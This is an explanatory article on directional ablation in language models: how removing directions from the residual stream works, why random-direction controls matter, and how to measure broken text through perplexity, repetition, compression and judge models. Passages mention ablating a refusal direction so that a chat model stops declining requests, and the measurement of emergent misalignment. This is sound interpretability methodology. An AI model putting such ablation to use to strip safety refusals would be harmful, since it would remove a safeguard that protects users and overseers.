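# Random-direction ablation in language models: when it breaks generated text, and how to tell general damage from a direction-specific effect

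## What it means to remove a direction from a language model

Researchers use directional ablation to test what some part of a language model's internal state does. They pick a direction in that state, delete the state's component along it while the model runs, and look at how the output changes. If a model normally declines certain requests and stops declining them once the direction is gone, the direction was probably involved in declining. But deletion can also damage the model, and a damaged model stops doing many things. Researchers therefore repeat the deletion along randomly chosen directions, as a control, and compare the results.

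### The state inside the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. A program picks one token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, generating text one token at a time. A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, first turns each token into a vector, which is a long list of numbers. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and a last step turns the final vector into next-token probabilities. Each layer has attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token's vector separately.

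*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) popularised the term residual stream for the vector that a transformer keeps at each token position. Every layer reads from this vector and adds its result back, so the state after any layer is the starting vector plus everything the layers have added so far. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes out this sum term by term to argue that the stream is the only channel between a model's components. What one layer adds stays until another layer cancels it, so an edit to the stream can reach every later layer and, through the attention heads, every later token.

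The number of entries in the vector is the width of the residual stream, d, which ranges from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones. A direction is a vector u of length one in this space, and the component of a state h along u is the dot product h·u. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole stream, along with all the matrices that interact with it, would leave the model's behaviour unchanged. In principle, then, the individual entries are not special, and a quantity that the model uses may lie along any direction.

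### Removing, adding and averaging

Directional ablation subtracts the state's component along u and leaves the rest alone:

h' = h − (h·u)u

Suppose a state has three dimensions, h = (7, −1, 2), and the direction to remove is u = (1/3, 2/3, 2/3). The component of h along u is (7 − 2 + 4)/3 = 3. Subtracting 3u = (1, 2, 2) gives h' = (6, −3, 0), whose component along u is (6 − 6 + 0)/3 = 0. All three entries changed, but a later layer that reads along any direction perpendicular to u still gets the same value as before, while one that reads along u now gets zero.

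To remove several directions at once, a researcher sets k mutually perpendicular unit vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix U and computes

h' = h − UUᵀh

Here Uᵀh is the list of the k components, and multiplying it by U gives the part of h that lies in the subspace. The number k is the rank of the removal. In the example, v = (2/3, 1/3, −2/3) is perpendicular to u, and h also has a component of 3 along v. Removing both directions from h leaves (4, −4, 2). Directions that researchers find from data usually overlap, so researchers must first convert them into a perpendicular set that spans the same subspace. Otherwise the formula subtracts the shared part more than once.

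h' is the closest vector to h that has no component along the removed directions. For this reason, *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) described the operation as the least harmful linear way to delete the information that a given classifier uses from a representation. "Least harmful" refers to distance here, and a small change along a direction on which the model depends heavily may do more damage than a large change along another direction.

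In chat models, researchers commonly apply the formula at every token position and every layer. Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, removed one direction at all 80 layers of Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight chat model from Meta, because later layers can restore a component removed at only one layer. This makes the test stricter, but it also makes the intervention much larger, with 80 edits per token instead of one.

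The method is older than chat models. In 2016 Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for a gender subspace in word embeddings, which are fixed vectors that represent words, and removed it from words that should be gender-neutral. Ravfogel and colleagues replaced the hand-picked directions with learned ones. Their procedure trains a linear classifier to predict the unwanted property, projects the data to remove the information that classifier uses, and repeats with a new classifier until none does better than guessing the most common class. The same group then applied the technique to BERT, a 2018 Google model that predicts missing words, to find out which grammatical information it uses. Directional ablation became widely used in chat models after a 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues applied it to refusal, and later work such as *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering* (2026) takes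 its formula directly from that study.

Many papers use steering as well as ablation. Steering adds the same multiple of the direction to every state, h' = h + αu, so each state's component along u shifts by α. Ablation subtracts each state's own component along u, which leaves that component at zero in every state. For the example vector, whose component is 3, steering with α = −3 would give the same result as ablation. But it would change a neighbouring token's component from 1 to −2, reversing its sign instead of removing it.

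Steering tests whether pushing the model's state along a direction is enough to produce a behaviour, while ablation tests whether the behaviour depends on that direction. Jalal-Kamali tried both on Llama-3.3-70B, which answered 42 of 100 mildly awkward requests, such as writing an unkind message, with a clarifying question instead of the text the user wanted. Steering at layer 40 with α between −12 and +12 moved the rate of such replies on 50 test prompts from 0 to 86 percent. The median state at that layer has a length of 12.1, so the strongest pushes were about as long as the median state.

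A third option sets the component to its average value instead of zero. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) ablated directions that separate one language from another with the formula h' = h − ((h − μ)·u)u, where μ is the average state at the layer. If the average component in the worked example were 2, this edit would move the state by one unit, compared with three for plain ablation. The choice matters most for a direction along which nearly every state has a large and similar component. Setting that component to its average leaves the state almost unchanged, while setting it to zero produces states unlike any that the later layers received in training.

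Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, name two kinds of harm that ablation can cause. Deletion is the loss of information about the input. Spoofing is the harm from the replacement value, which may make the model treat the input as a different one or make later computation incoherent. They estimated how much each contributes in GPT-2-small, on a task where the model must complete a sentence with the right name. For each attention head and feed-forward block, they searched for the constant replacement that hurt the model least. For the median component, this constant caused 11.1 percent of the loss that zero caused and 33.0 percent of the loss that the average caused. Any constant deletes the same information about the input, so the extra loss from using zero or the average must come from spoofing. These percentages are for whole heads and blocks and may not hold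 for single directions. But the result shows that a large drop in performance after zeroing a component is poor evidence that the model needed the information in it.

### Drawing a random direction

To draw a random direction, a researcher samples d numbers independently from a normal (Gaussian) distribution with mean zero and divides the vector by its length. The vector's probability density depends only on its length, so every direction is equally likely. Sampling the numbers uniformly between −1 and 1 would make directions towards the corners of a cube more likely than others.

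Two directions drawn this way in a space with many dimensions are almost perpendicular. The cosine of the angle between two unit vectors equals their dot product, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Suppose u is a fixed direction and r is drawn at random. If we describe r by its coordinates along d perpendicular axes, with u as the first axis, then the cosine between r and u is r's first coordinate. The squares of the coordinates add up to 1, and no axis is favoured, so each square is 1/d on average. The cosine therefore has a typical size of 1/√d. In three dimensions that is 0.58, which is far from perpendicular. At d = 4,096 it is 1/64, or about 0.016, and the angle is typically within a degree of a right angle. For Llama-3.3-70B, where d is 8,192, the formula gives about 0.011, and Jalal-Kamali reports a cosine of 0.01 for the random control.

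This makes a random direction usable as a control, because removing r hardly changes the component along u. The control is also weak for the same reason. A random direction is usually almost perpendicular to the state h as well, so removing one tends to change h very little, while a direction found from data may account for far more of h.

Researchers match the random intervention to the real one in some respect. A rank-matched control removes the same number of directions, and a norm-matched control moves the state by the same distance. Srivastav's steering experiments used norm matching. At layer 18 of Qwen 3.5-2B, a push along the language direction turned English output into text with 99.4 percent Chinese characters, while a random push of equal length produced text with 2.7 percent.

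Random directions can still affect a model's output, though. When *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the model OLMo along a single random direction, the rate of the story category under study (labelled SOCIAL) fell by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. The direction under study had much larger effects, so the finding held, but a weaker one might not have. *Many Are My Names* (2026) tested 50 random directions at each of three layers, scaled to match real features of the model, and 36, 30 and 20 of them passed the paper's screen for effects on the text. None reproduced the effects that some of the real features had on the model's assistant character. Results also vary from one random direction to the next. On a sentence-reasoning task, *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) found enough variation that a researcher using a single random baseline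 could wrongly conclude that a feature does not matter.

### What a vanished behaviour can mean

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Amnesic Probing*, their study of BERT, that any change to a representation may lower a model's performance, whether or not it removes information the task requires. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. If the random removal does as much harm as the targeted one, they conclude that there is no evidence that the model uses the targeted property. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated part of this work in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* and found that the control can overturn a result, because removing several hundred random directions was enough to wreck word prediction.

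Srivastav ablated the language direction at the last layer of Qwen 3.5-2B, a chat model, and the share of Chinese characters in replies to Chinese prompts fell from 89.0 to 17.6 percent. Ablating it in the early and middle layers left the share unchanged. Srivastav suggests that the model falls back on English once the Chinese signal is gone, and the replies did shift towards English. But steering at the last layer makes the text collapse into repetition, and the random controls Srivastav describes were for the steering edits, not the ablation. The drop in Chinese characters alone does not show whether the model changed language or broke down.

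General damage is a loss of output quality that removing any one of many different directions can cause. In its severe form, called fluency collapse, the text becomes repetitive, ungrammatical or meaningless. If matched random removals cause the same collapse, the disappearance of a behaviour is no evidence about the chosen direction, because the collapse would have removed almost every behaviour.

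Removing a chosen direction can also ruin the output whatever the prompt, while matched random removals leave it readable. This effect is direction-specific, but a researcher who counts only refusals will see them vanish when the chosen direction is removed and persist under random removals, and may conclude that the direction controls refusal when in fact the model cannot write a sentence without it. There are good reasons to expect such directions. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) collects findings that the states of unrelated tokens tend to point the same way and that a few outlier dimensions in the residual stream reach unusually large values. States thus have a large common component, nearly the same for all inputs at a given layer, and a random direction among thousands of dimensions will practically never closely match it. Detecting this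 kind of damage therefore requires scoring text quality on prompts unrelated to the behaviour, rather than testing more random directions.

Researchers usually hope that removing a direction will change one behaviour and leave the text otherwise intact. Jalal-Kamali's ablation comes close to this. Removing the direction cut the number of clarifying questions from 21 to 9 on 50 test prompts, and from 23 to 5 in a second run that swapped the training and test halves. Removing a random direction left the counts at 19 and 23, although the wording of 42 of the 50 replies in the first run and 44 in the second differed from the untouched model's. However, incoherent replies would also contain fewer clarifying questions, and Jalal-Kamali's remark that the text stayed fluent is about the steering runs. The two removals may also have differed in size even though the direction vectors were equally long,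 because the distance a removal moves the state depends on how much of the state lay along the direction.

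## How broken text is measured

To tell a lost behaviour from broken text, a researcher needs a separate score for text quality. Several are in use, and most of them pick up one kind of broken text and miss another. Three invented replies to a question about someone's day show the differences:

- Fluent: "The rain stopped at noon, so we walked home along the river."
- Looping: "The rain stopped. The rain stopped. The rain stopped. The rain stopped."
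- Word salad: "River noon the so stopped along home rain we the at walked."

Each has twelve words, and the word salad is the fluent reply in shuffled order.

### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how improbable a text is under a model. For a text of T tokens it is

PPL = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after reading the ones before it. A model that gives every token a probability of 0.1 has a perplexity of 10, and one that gives every token 0.5 has a perplexity of 2, so lower values mean better prediction.

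Many researchers compare the perplexity of a fixed, human-written text under the intact and the ablated model. Because the model generates no text, the score takes little compute and isn't affected by chance differences between outputs. But the model predicts each token from the human-written text before it, not from its own earlier output, so the score misses errors that build up over a long answer.

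The score can also improve when the model gets worse. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) deleted parts of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small chat model from Google, and measured the probability it assigned to 50 transcribed answers from people without language impairments. Deleting one feed-forward matrix at layer 10 raised the average log-probability per token from −11.27 to −8.54, so perplexity fell from about 78,000 to about 5,100. The researchers suggest that the damaged model puts more probability on common words, such as articles, which appear in any text. The intact model's perplexity was very high, meaning it already predicted these transcripts very poorly, so a text it predicts well would make a fairer test.

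A researcher can score an ablated model's output by computing its perplexity under the intact model. The ablated model is a poor choice for scoring because it may give a high probability to its own nonsense. Suppose that each word in the three samples is one token, and that the intact model gives every word of the fluent reply a probability of 0.1 and every word of the word salad 0.001. In the looping reply, it gives the first three words 0.1 each and the nine repeated ones 0.9 each. The perplexities are then 10 for the fluent reply, 1,000 for the word salad and 1.9 for the loop. A researcher who looks only for high perplexity will catch the word salad but rate the loop as the best of the three. Each further copy of the sentence would bring the loop's perplexity closer to 1.1.

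The rising probability in this example is realistic. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, found that the probability of a repeated phrase grows with each repetition, for the vast majority of phrases they tried and even for randomly sampled ones. Each copy makes the next one more likely, so a program that always picks the most probable token tends to stay in the loop. *Learning to Break the Loop* (2022) tracks the effect by feeding a model the same sentence up to 100 times and computing the average token probability of each copy:

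TPₙ = (1/L) Σₗ p(xₙ,ₗ | all earlier tokens)

Here L is the number of tokens in the sentence and xₙ,ₗ is token l of copy n.

Holtzman and colleagues measured both kinds of failure in an undamaged model, GPT-2 Large, by having it continue 5,000 web texts for up to 200 tokens. Human text had a perplexity of 12.38 under the model. Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, produced text with a perplexity of 1.50, and 73.66 percent of the passages ended in a loop. Pure sampling, which draws each token at random according to its probability, produced text with a perplexity of 22.73. Only 0.22 percent of those passages ended in a loop, but the text drifted into incoherence. In *Mirostat*, Basu, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020) call the repetition the boredom trap and the incoherence the confusion trap, and report that repetition varies almost linearly with the logarithm of perplexity.

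Perplexity is therefore suspicious when it is far below or far above the value for normal text. *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them* (2025) reports surprisingly low values for degenerate output and recommends adding other measures. Perplexity also has to be examined one output at a time, because an average can hide broken text. If half of a model's outputs loop at a perplexity of 1.5 and the other half are word salad at 100, the perplexity over the whole set is about 12, which is almost exactly the human figure above.

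### Distance from the intact model

A researcher can also skip the question of quality and measure how much the ablation changed the model's predictions. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities p of the intact model and q of the ablated one:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σᵥ p(v) log( p(v) / q(v) )

The sum runs over all tokens v in the vocabulary, and the result is zero only when both models give every token the same probability. Researchers average the result over many positions in a text. A simpler measure, top-1 agreement, is the share of positions where both models have the same most probable token.

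KL divergence and whether the top token changes can rank two ablations differently. Suppose there are three possible tokens, and the intact model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. An ablated model with 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 has a KL divergence of 0.09 from the intact model, but its top token has changed. A second ablated model with 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has a KL divergence of 0.96 but keeps the same top token. Under greedy decoding, only the first ablated model would produce a different token at this point.

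Neither measure separates damage from harmless change. After a single changed token, the rest of a reply also differs, but it may be just as good. This is probably why removing a random direction from Llama-3.3-70B reworded most replies but barely changed the number of clarifying questions. Both measures also detect the intended effect, since a model that no longer asks clarifying questions must predict different tokens at the start of its reply. They are most useful on text unrelated to the behaviour, where a successful removal should change little.

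### Repetition, compressibility and length

Loops are easy to find by counting. Distinct-n is the number of different n-grams (runs of n words or tokens) in a text divided by the total number. The looping sample has 3 different words out of 12 and 3 different word pairs out of 11. Holtzman and colleagues counted a text as repetitive if it ended with a phrase of at least two tokens that occurred three or more times in a row.

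| Score | Fluent | Looping | Word salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Distinct-1 (words) | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| Distinct-2 (word pairs) | 1.00 | 0.27 | 1.00 |
| Ends in a phrase repeated three times | no | yes | no |
| Perplexity, with the probabilities assumed above | 10 | 1.9 | 1,000 |

The counts are the same for the word salad and the fluent reply, because shuffling words does not make them less varied. Distinct-n also falls as a text gets longer, since even good writing reuses common words, so it can only be used to compare texts of similar length. Undamaged models already repeat themselves more than people do. *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training* (2019) found that a model's most probable next tokens on a held-out text included roughly 40 percent fewer different tokens than the real next tokens did. The right baseline for an ablated model is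 therefore the intact model with the same decoding settings, not human text.

The compression ratio is a single number that detects repeated phrases of any length. Programs such as zlib store the first copy of a phrase and replace later copies with short instructions to repeat it. *Centered Ablation* (Dang and Ngo, 2026) calls an output degenerate if it is at least 200 bytes long and zlib shrinks it to less than 0.2 of its length, while normal prose of that length shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.6. Twelve copies of "The rain stopped.", each followed by a space, take up 216 bytes, which zlib compresses to about 30, a ratio of 0.14. The four copies in the sample compress to nearly the same size, but they are only about 70 bytes long to begin with, so their ratio is about 0.4, which looks normal. The test therefore needs long outputs and misses a model whose replies collapse into a few characters.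 It should also miss word salad, which is no more repetitive than normal prose.

Length is the crudest score, but it detects empty replies, single punctuation marks and answers that run on until the program stops them. It is also worth recording because it can affect other scores, including a judge model's rating of a quality such as empathy.

### Weight lesions and a symptom battery

Roll and colleagues scored broken text in more detail with their Text Aphasia Battery. It adapts a clinical test for aphasia, the loss of language ability after brain damage, to written output. The battery prompts a model to tell a story or describe a scene, pick the word that fits a description, answer yes-or-no questions, and repeat words or sentences. For each reply, a judge model (Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash) marks 21 symptoms as present or absent. These include perseveration (getting stuck on the same words),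 invented words, missing function words, unclear meaning, and drifting off topic. Repetitive loops and word salad therefore get different marks, whereas most single scores would detect only one of them.

The experiments damage weights, not directions. Each lesion zeroes entries of one weight matrix W at random:

W' = W ⊙ M

The symbol ⊙ means multiplication entry by entry, and each entry of M is 0 with probability s and 1 otherwise. The severity s runs from 0.25 to 1, and at s = 1 the whole matrix is zeroed. These lesions are useful here because they produce many kinds of broken text for testing the scores, but given how they work, they don't show how harmful removing a random direction is.

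Roll and colleagues collected 112,426 replies from five lesioned models with about a billion weights each, using 20 prompts and greedy decoding. Key matrices help attention heads select the earlier tokens they read from. With the key matrix at layer 12 deleted, Gemma-3-1B-IT kept repeating the description when given a scene in which a boy pushes a girl. Deleting the gate matrix at layer 0, which controls how strongly the units of a feed-forward block respond, produced a string of "the" and full stops.

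To test whether it matters which weights are lost, they deleted the key matrices in the first 13 of the model's 26 layers (3.8 million weights) and, separately, the gate matrices in the same layers (103.5 million weights). As a control, they zeroed the same number of weights at random, with three draws for each size.

| Lesion in Gemma-3-1B-IT | Mean length in words | Share of distinct words | Perseveration rate |
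|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.4 | 0.471 | 0.000 |
| Key matrices | 2.9 | 0.155 | 0.050 |
| Same number of weights at random | 27.3 | 0.475 | 0.000 |
| Gate matrices | 1.0 | 0.050 | 0.000 |
| Same number of weights at random | 36.3 | 0.500 | 0.017 |

Length and lexical diversity clearly separate the targeted lesions from the random ones, but perseveration does not. With 20 prompts, a perseveration rate of 0.050 is a single reply. The gate lesion did the most damage, yet its perseveration rate is zero because its replies contain only punctuation and so have no words to repeat. Diversity detects this damage only because the replies seem to have been pooled before counting. Pooling 20 identical one-item replies gives the gate lesion's diversity score of 0.050. Computed separately for each reply, diversity would be 1.0, the best possible score.

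Fuller scoring with the symptom battery found many faulty replies after random lesions that look harmless in the table. After the larger random lesion, 97 percent of replies had at least one symptom, compared with 90 percent after the gate lesion. Replies can therefore be faulty despite having a normal length and a varied vocabulary, but without a figure for the intact model under the same scoring, it is hard to know how much of this the lesion caused. At 75 percent severity, the random control had a lower share of distinct words than the gate lesion, 0.289 against 0.365. At full severity, with more weights removed, the random control's share rose to 0.565. Chance may explain this reversal, since there were only three random draws. The comparison is good evidence that the choice of weights matters as well as their number, but poor evidence that random damage has no effect.

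Decoding settings also affect these scores. In the story and scene prompts, the rate of repetition, stock phrases and drifting off topic averaged 33.4 percent in lesioned models and 32.3 percent in intact ones. The intact rate was already high because greedy decoding encourages loops. When Roll and colleagues sampled at a moderate temperature and added a repetition penalty, which makes tokens less probable once they have appeared, the loops after gate lesions disappeared. Any score that counts repetition can therefore fail to detect a collapse when such a penalty is used.

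The battery also shows that two interventions can shift next-token predictions equally far, as measured by KL divergence, and still break text in different ways. Roll and colleagues paired each feed-forward lesion with an attention lesion that had almost the same KL divergence from the intact model. Across 96 pairs, the two lesions' symptom profiles differed by a median of 28.3 percentage points (the square root of the summed squared differences in symptom rates). Each rate rests on only 20 prompts, so chance probably accounts for part of this difference. A random control matched on KL divergence alone may therefore damage text differently from the intervention it is compared with.

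### Judge models on collapsed text

A judge model can in principle catch both loops and word salad, because it reads the text instead of counting words. A researcher prompts it with a reply and a scale and records its score. Its weak point is reliability. When Roll and colleagues had a second model mark 10 of the symptoms on 300 replies, it agreed with the original judge on 93.6 percent of the marks. But most symptoms are absent from most replies, so two judges that rarely mark anything will agree most of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.455. With a judge from the Qwen family, kappa was 0.026, hardly better than chance.

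Judges disagree much more on collapsed text. Dang and Ngo gave two widely used judges the same 120 degenerate outputs and asked whether each output showed a certain behaviour. One judge answered yes for 1.7 percent of them and the other for 98.3 percent, although the two agreed on fluent outputs from the same model. Neither answer is useful, because text that repeats a few words shows neither the behaviour nor its absence.

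This kind of error can produce a large false result. Dang and Ngo compared two interventions on one model, using the judge that marks collapsed text as positive, and found positive rates of 64.8 and 18.4 percent, a gap of 46 points. But half of the first intervention's outputs had collapsed, and these contributed about 49 points of its 64.8 percent rate. When Dang and Ngo used the compression test to count degenerate outputs as negative, the rates became 15.8 and 17.3 percent, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Anyone who relies on a judge should therefore test it on deliberately broken text first.

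### Coherence floors and selection bias

A coherence floor is the minimum coherence an answer needs before it can count as showing the behaviour being measured. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) uses a rule from earlier work on models that turn broadly harmful after training on narrow bad advice. A judge rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment (how far it is from being harmful) and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned only if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, so gibberish cannot raise the misalignment rate.

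These thresholds are less precise than they look. Nadaf found that the judge's alignment scores took only about ten different values, so the rate depends mostly on how often the judge gave one particular score. If coherence scores cluster in the same way, a small change in the minimum score could include or exclude many answers.

The floor also protects against only one of two errors. Under Nadaf's rule, a broken answer counts as not misaligned, so an intervention that breaks every answer brings the rate to zero and looks like a complete success. Computing the rate only among unbroken answers avoids this, but those answers may not be typical.

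Suppose a model answers 50 open-ended questions and 50 factual ones. The behaviour appears in 45 of the open-ended answers and 15 of the factual ones, or 60 percent overall. An ablation then breaks 40 of the open-ended answers and 10 of the factual ones, regardless of whether they showed the behaviour. Of the intact answers, 9 of 10 open-ended and 12 of 40 factual ones still show it, 21 in all. Counting broken answers as negative gives a rate of 21 percent, and discarding them gives 42 percent. Both look like a reduction from 60 percent, although the ablation only broke text and did not change the behaviour in the intact answers.

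Filtering can discard a large share of answers. In the aphasia study, leaving out every reply marked as repetitive or formulaic removed 44 percent of the replies, reducing them from 112,426 to 62,862. The choice of filter also changed the main result, the distance between the symptom profiles of attention and feed-forward lesions. This distance was 3.73 percentage points with all replies, 3.81 after a mild filter for degenerate text, and 2.65 after a strict filter that also removed off-topic replies.

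Researchers can remove part of the bias by comparing the ablated model with the intact model on the same surviving prompts. In the invented example, the intact model would also show the behaviour on about 21 of those 50 prompts, so the apparent effect vanishes. This works only if answers break at random within each kind of question. A more cautious researcher can report the full range of possible rates. With 50 of 100 answers unreadable and 21 of the rest positive, the true rate could be anywhere from 21 percent, if none of the lost answers would have shown the behaviour, to 71 percent, if all would have. The range is as wide as the share of discarded answers, so researchers can conclude little about the behaviour when an ablation breaks half of them.

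## Why removing random directions can break text

Removing one random direction from a language model rarely does visible harm, but removing several hundred at many layers may leave the model unable to write a sentence. A short calculation explains much of this difference. It gives the share of a state that lies in a random subspace, and then what is still available to a later layer after one removal or after twenty.

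### How much a random cut removes

A random direction captures on average 1/d of the squared length of a state h, consistent with the typical cosine of 1/√d between random directions. A random subspace is spanned by k perpendicular random directions, so it captures on average k/d of the squared length. This holds for any state, however unevenly the model uses its directions, because the average is over random choices of subspace.

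The share of a state's squared length that ablation removes varies little when k, the number of random directions, is large. Its standard deviation is about √(2(k/d)(1 − k/d)/d), where d is the width of the stream. Removing 410 random directions from a stream 4,096 wide therefore removes 10 percent of the squared length on average, with a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points. For a single direction, the standard deviation is larger than the average, which is one reason results from single random directions differ so much.

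Measurements by Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond Accuracy* agree with the rule. They took the differences between a model's states for the same maths problem in two languages, and measured how much of their squared length a random subspace of rank 100 contained. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, whose stream is 3,584 wide, it contained 2.8 percent, which matches 100/3,584. A subspace of the same rank that they had fitted to such differences contained 74.0 percent, so two removals of equal rank can differ in size by a factor of 26.

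### What a later layer can still read

For a single state, a random removal does two things. It shrinks the state, and it pushes it sideways:

h' = (1 − k/d)h + w

The vector w is perpendicular to h and equally likely to point in any perpendicular direction. Its length is about ‖h‖√((k/d)(1 − k/d)), because the squared length of the whole state after removal is about (1 − k/d)‖h‖². If ‖h‖ = 100 and k/d = 0.1, the component along h shrinks to about 90 and the perpendicular component is about 30, so the new state has a length of about 94.9.

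Suppose the model stores a feature, such as whether the current word is plural, along a unit vector f. The feature's coefficient is a = f·h, and a later layer that uses the feature computes this product. After the cut, the layer gets

f·h' ≈ a(1 − k/d) ± ‖h‖√((k/d)(1 − k/d)/d)

The first term is the signal, and the second is noise with mean zero and a standard deviation equal to the length of w divided by √d, because w points in a random direction relative to f. This noise is crosstalk, because the sideways push carries unrelated contents of the state into the reading.

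With d = 4,096, k = 410, ‖h‖ = 100 and a = 5, the signal falls from 5 to 4.5 and the noise is 30/64, or 0.47. A layer could still tell the feature's presence from its absence almost without error, so one such cut is mild even though it deletes 410 directions. The signal-to-noise ratio is

m √((1 − k/d)/(k/d)), where m = a√d/‖h‖

Here m is the feature's coefficient divided by the state's typical component along a random direction. That component is 100/64, or about 1.6. In the example, m is 3.2 and the ratio is 9.6. For a given m, the effect depends on the share of the width removed, not the number of directions, so removing 32 directions is a large cut in a toy model 128 wide and a trivial one in a chat model.

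For a single random direction, the formula gives a noise of 0.02, and measured effects are also small. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports the cross-entropy (the logarithm of perplexity) of eight models after deleting one random direction, averaged over five draws. The largest change was 0.013, from 3.149 to 3.162 in Pythia-1.4B. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), deleting random two-dimensional subspaces had zero or near-zero effect in all six models tested. Punglia and colleagues trained linear classifiers to identify a prompt's language from intact states, then applied them without retraining to states with a random subspace removed. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent at the layers they selected for this comparison. Removing ten fitted language directions instead cut it to between 24.3 and 35.7 percent in three of four models.

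### Twenty cuts with fresh subspaces

Suppose a researcher draws a new random subspace at each of 20 layers and removes 10 percent of the state's dimensions each time, while the layers add nothing to the state. Each cut multiplies the signal by 0.9, shrinks the noise from earlier cuts by the same factor, and adds new noise in proportion to the state's current length. After n cuts, the remaining share of the squared length is q = (1 − k/d)ⁿ, the signal is aq, and the noise is ‖h‖√(q(1 − q)/d).

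| Fresh 10 percent cuts | Squared length left | Signal | Noise | Ratio | Feature misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 4.50 | 0.47 | 9.6 | under 0.0001% |
| 5 | 59% | 2.95 | 0.77 | 3.8 | 3% |
| 10 | 35% | 1.74 | 0.74 | 2.3 | 12% |
| 20 | 12% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 1.2 | 28% |

For the last column, we assume that the layer classifies the feature as present or absent by comparing its reading with half the remaining signal. After 20 cuts, the layer would be wrong more than a quarter of the time. Twenty cuts that each remove a new random 10 percent of directions have the same effect on this reading as a single cut that removes 88 percent of all directions.

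The 20 subspaces have 8,200 dimensions in total, twice the width of the stream, but 12 percent of the squared length remains because random subspaces of this size overlap. Each new cut subtracts a vector that lies partly in the subspaces removed earlier, which puts a little back into them. Small subspaces hardly overlap. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) reports a mean angle of about 88.7 degrees between two random low-rank subspaces in a stream roughly 4,000 wide. The amounts removed by fresh low-rank cuts therefore add up almost exactly, and 20 cuts of four directions each would remove about 2 percent.

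If the researcher instead removes the same subspace at every layer, only the first of the 20 cuts removes anything, so the signal stays at 4.5 and the noise at 0.47. In a real model, each layer adds to the state, and removing a fixed subspace takes 10 percent from each layer's output once. If the feature builds up in 20 equal steps of 0.25, with a cut after each, the fixed subspace again leaves 4.5. Fresh subspaces leave only 1.98, because they cut the earliest contributions 20 times. Jalal-Kamali's control used one fixed random direction, so despite its 80 edits it removed only about one part in 8,192 of each state's squared length. The two kinds of control are not interchangeable, because redrawing the directions at every layer removes much more of the signal than keeping them fixed.

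### What normalisation restores

Before each attention or feed-forward block, a transformer rescales the state to a standard length. LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the entries, while RMSNorm, which Llama and Qwen models use, only rescales. After the 20 fresh cuts the state is only 34.9 long. Rescaling it to 100 raises the signal from 0.61 to 1.74 and the noise from 0.51 to 1.46, so their ratio stays at 1.2. A layer with its original threshold of 2.5 would then detect the feature about 30 percent of the time when it is present, whereas without rescaling it would hardly ever detect it.

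*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) compares the effects of losing length and losing direction in ten chat models. At one token position and one early layer, Guda took the part of the state that covers nearly all directions and either halved it or scrambled it by shuffling and sign-flipping its entries, which keeps its length but destroys its direction. Halving changed the next-token probabilities by a KL divergence of 0.047, while scrambling changed them by 2.8, about 60 times as much.

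Rescaling is sometimes harmful. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) found that lengthening or shortening the states of TinyLlama-1.1B raised the loss about five times as much as rotating them by the same small distance. They suspect RMSNorm is the cause, although Guda's models include Llama and Qwen, which also use it. Rescaling may do harm because normalisation corrects only the input to a block. The residual stream keeps its wrong length, so the block's output has too much or too little weight when the model adds it back.

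### Removing and injecting at equal distance

A norm-matched control for a removal can instead be an injection, much like steering. The 10 percent cut removes a tenth of the state's squared length, so it moves a state of length 100 by 31.6. Removing the state's component along one random unit direction r moves it only about 1.6. To match the cut, the control must subtract 31.6r, which is about 20 times the size of that component. This changes the component from about 1.6 or −1.6 to around −30 and lengthens the state to about 104.9.

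Injection and removal have nearly the same effect on a generic linear reader. The injected vector is almost perpendicular to f, so its noise is 31.6/64, or 0.49, compared with 0.47 for the removal. The signal stays at 5 under injection and falls to 4.5 under removal, but after rescaling to length 100 the values are 4.8 and 4.7. Only a layer that happens to read close to r picks up the full 31.6, and few layers are likely to do so because r is drawn at random.

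The difference between removing a direction and injecting a vector matters more across tokens and layers. An injected vector moves every token's state the same way, whereas a removal subtracts a different vector from each state. Removing the same subspace 20 times is no worse than removing it once if the layers write nothing new into it. But subtracting 31.6r at 20 layers adds up to 632, more than six times the length of the state, and produces noise of 9.9 for a generic reader. Injecting a new random direction at each layer reduces that noise to 2.2 because the pushes partly cancel, although removing a new direction at each layer is worse than removing the same one repeatedly. A researcher who measures how far the removal moves the state in the intact model and injects that amount at every layer may therefore break the text even though the removal would not.

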